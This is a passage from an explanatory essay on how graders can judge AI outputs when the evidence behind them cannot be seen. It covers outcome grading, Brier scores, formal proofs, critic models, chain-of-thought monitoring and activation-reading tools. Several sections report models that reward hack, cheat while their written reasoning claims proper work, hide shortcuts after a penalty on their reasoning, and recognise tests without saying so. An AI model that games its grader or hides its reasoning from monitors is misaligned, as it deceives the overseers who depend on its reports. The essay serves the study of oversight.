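Later work has looked at models that write out their reasoning. These models sometimes learn to "reward hack", or earn a reward without doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes this in downloadable models. When the researchers penalized models for drifting too far from the original model, one model learned to cheat while its written reasoning described solving the problem properly.

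Google found a similar gap in a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

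If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 by the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Shortcuts that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the words that reveal them fell by more than half. Someone who tracked only those words would have thought the problem was going away. However, Google's two measures may not count the same events, and the run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

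Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The same concern applies to a grader who rejects a diagnosis because the model reports using a feature nobody can see. The model may then stop reporting the feature but still give the same diagnosis.

### Reasons to keep the rule

Even so, graders are often right to ask for visible evidence, because many accurate predictions rest on artifacts. A grader who judged only accuracy would have approved the pneumonia model that recognized hospitals and the knee X-ray models that seemed to detect beer drinking. A radiologist who asked what in the lung or knee supported the predictions would have had good reason to reject both.

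People affected by a decision also need reasons that they can dispute. If a bank says it refused a loan because of two missed payments, the applicant can show that they made the payments. They can't dispute "a pattern in your data predicts default", even if the pattern is real. But a stated reason helps only if the decision depended on it. If the model used the applicant's address and made up a reason about missed payments, the applicant will waste time disproving something that played no part in the decision.

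Unexplained claims are also easy to fake. The maker of a cancer detector could attribute every false alarm to cancer too early to see, and nobody could refute this for years. Giving a model credit for unsupported statements could train it to make more of them. If the model added 900 false guesses to the 100 outputs in the example, the share of true outputs would fall from 30% to 3%. Accuracy measured before a change in grading may therefore not hold afterward.

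For these reasons, a grader can reasonably withhold credit from an unsupported output when nobody knows how often similar outputs have been true, but that is different from marking it false. Liu and colleagues label claims that nobody can check "unknown", and a grader who uses that label can leave those claims out of training until there is better evidence, which need not be something the grader can see.

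### Waiting for the outcome

The most direct alternative is to grade a prediction by what happens. This can work for predictions of illness, the weather or loan repayment, even when they are based on features nobody can see. Where an archive of past cases exists, as it does for mammograms, researchers do not have to wait for the outcomes.

Some claims, such as whether a summary is fair or what a historical figure privately believed, have no later outcome to check them against. Even when there is an outcome, it can mislead if people act on the prediction. If doctors treat a flagged patient and she never develops the disease, the prediction looks wrong even though it may have led them to prevent the disease.

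A measured outcome may also be easier to achieve than the real goal, as with the two simple tests that Wen and colleagues rewarded. A grader would still need the tests for artifacts described earlier.

### Asking for a probability

A model could also give a probability instead of a flat statement. The grader would then need a scoring method that makes it pay to be honest. One such method is the Brier score, which charges a penalty of (q − y)², where q is the probability that the model states and y is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it does not. If the claim really has a probability p of being true, the average penalty is

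p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model can influence only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. For one of the 100 outputs with a 30% chance of being true, stating 30% gives an average penalty of 0.21. The average penalty is 0.30 for stating 0% and 0.70 for stating 100%. Someone given the 30% estimate can compare it with their own threshold, which depends on how bad each error would be for them.

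By contrast, Wen and colleagues paid their programming judges on a scale designed to discourage them from answering "50%". They warn against reading the judges' confidence as true probabilities.

Probabilities can be used for any kind of claim that comes in large numbers and that someone can eventually check, such as birthplaces, diagnoses and answers to factual questions, but they still require a source of truth. If y records whether a grader accepted the claim, training with the same formula makes the model predict the grader's approval, as the human simulator does. Probabilities that are well calibrated for one set of clinics, as the beer model's could have been, may also be useless everywhere else.

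### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a grader can accept a result without seeing why it is true. Programs called proof checkers, such as Lean, confirm that every step of a formally written proof follows from the earlier ones. A proof can be valid even if it is too long for anyone to read or rests on an idea that no person would have had.

The same method works for software if someone first writes down exactly what the program should do. Requiring a proof would have caught the faulty programs that passed every test in Wen and colleagues' study. Experts have traditionally needed a lot of time to write such proofs, a practice called formal verification. But language models are making it feasible at a much larger scale, according to work featured on *Frontier Red Team*, a page by the Anthropic group that stress-tests the company's AI systems.

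People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A program can provably sort patients by risk score and still be useless if the scores are wrong. No proof can establish that a shadow on an X-ray is a tumor, because that is a fact about a patient and does not follow from definitions.

### Help from other models

A second model can look for mistakes in the first model's output and show them to the grader. Wen and colleagues list several versions, including written critiques, debates between models, and programs that generate test cases. They also point out that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

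This approach suits outputs that people can judge once they know where to look. A critic could have searched the passage for the invented economic statistics and reported that they were not there. It could also point out evidence for an output, such as the strip of carrot that the labelers of the POPE photographs missed.

A critic model is much less useful when people cannot see the evidence. It may flag the same mammogram as suspicious, but the grader then has two unexplained results instead of one. If both models trained on the same images, they may also rely on the same artifact.

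Other models can also read the first model's written reasoning in bulk. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that checking models' work by hand is unlikely to keep up as their outputs become more complex, and that monitoring their written reasoning is a promising approach. Reading the reasoning can reveal that an answer came from a shortcut, if the model writes that down.

That condition may hold less often in newer models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

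### Reading what happens inside a model

If a model leaves its real reasons out of its answer, researchers can look for them in its activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model for this purpose. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

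This avoids one problem with the vault's reporter, because nobody has to label the descriptions as right or wrong. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers checked important findings with other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped them find cases where the model apparently recognized that it was being tested but did not say so.

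Wen and colleagues tested one such tool, a probe, on two models. It detected faulty programs almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.993) in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training.

Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain every mechanism in a model, which Lindsey says has proved difficult, and toward tools that can improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Smith and seven colleagues, announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text works well enough to support monitors Anthropic already uses, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

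Reading activations can in principle work on any kind of output, if the grader has access to the model's internals. It could show that a birthplace came from a surname, or that a description of an X-ray came from the wording of a question. It may work less well for a texture that has no name, because the tool has to describe what it finds in words. If developers used such a tool to penalize a model during training, the model might learn to keep the penalized reason out of the tool's descriptions, repeating Google's accident.

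The tool examines the model, not the patient. If it showed that a high cancer score depended on a clinic's marker, a grader could reject the score at once. If it showed that the score depended on a faint texture in the breast, the grader would still need later diagnoses to find out whether that texture comes before cancer.
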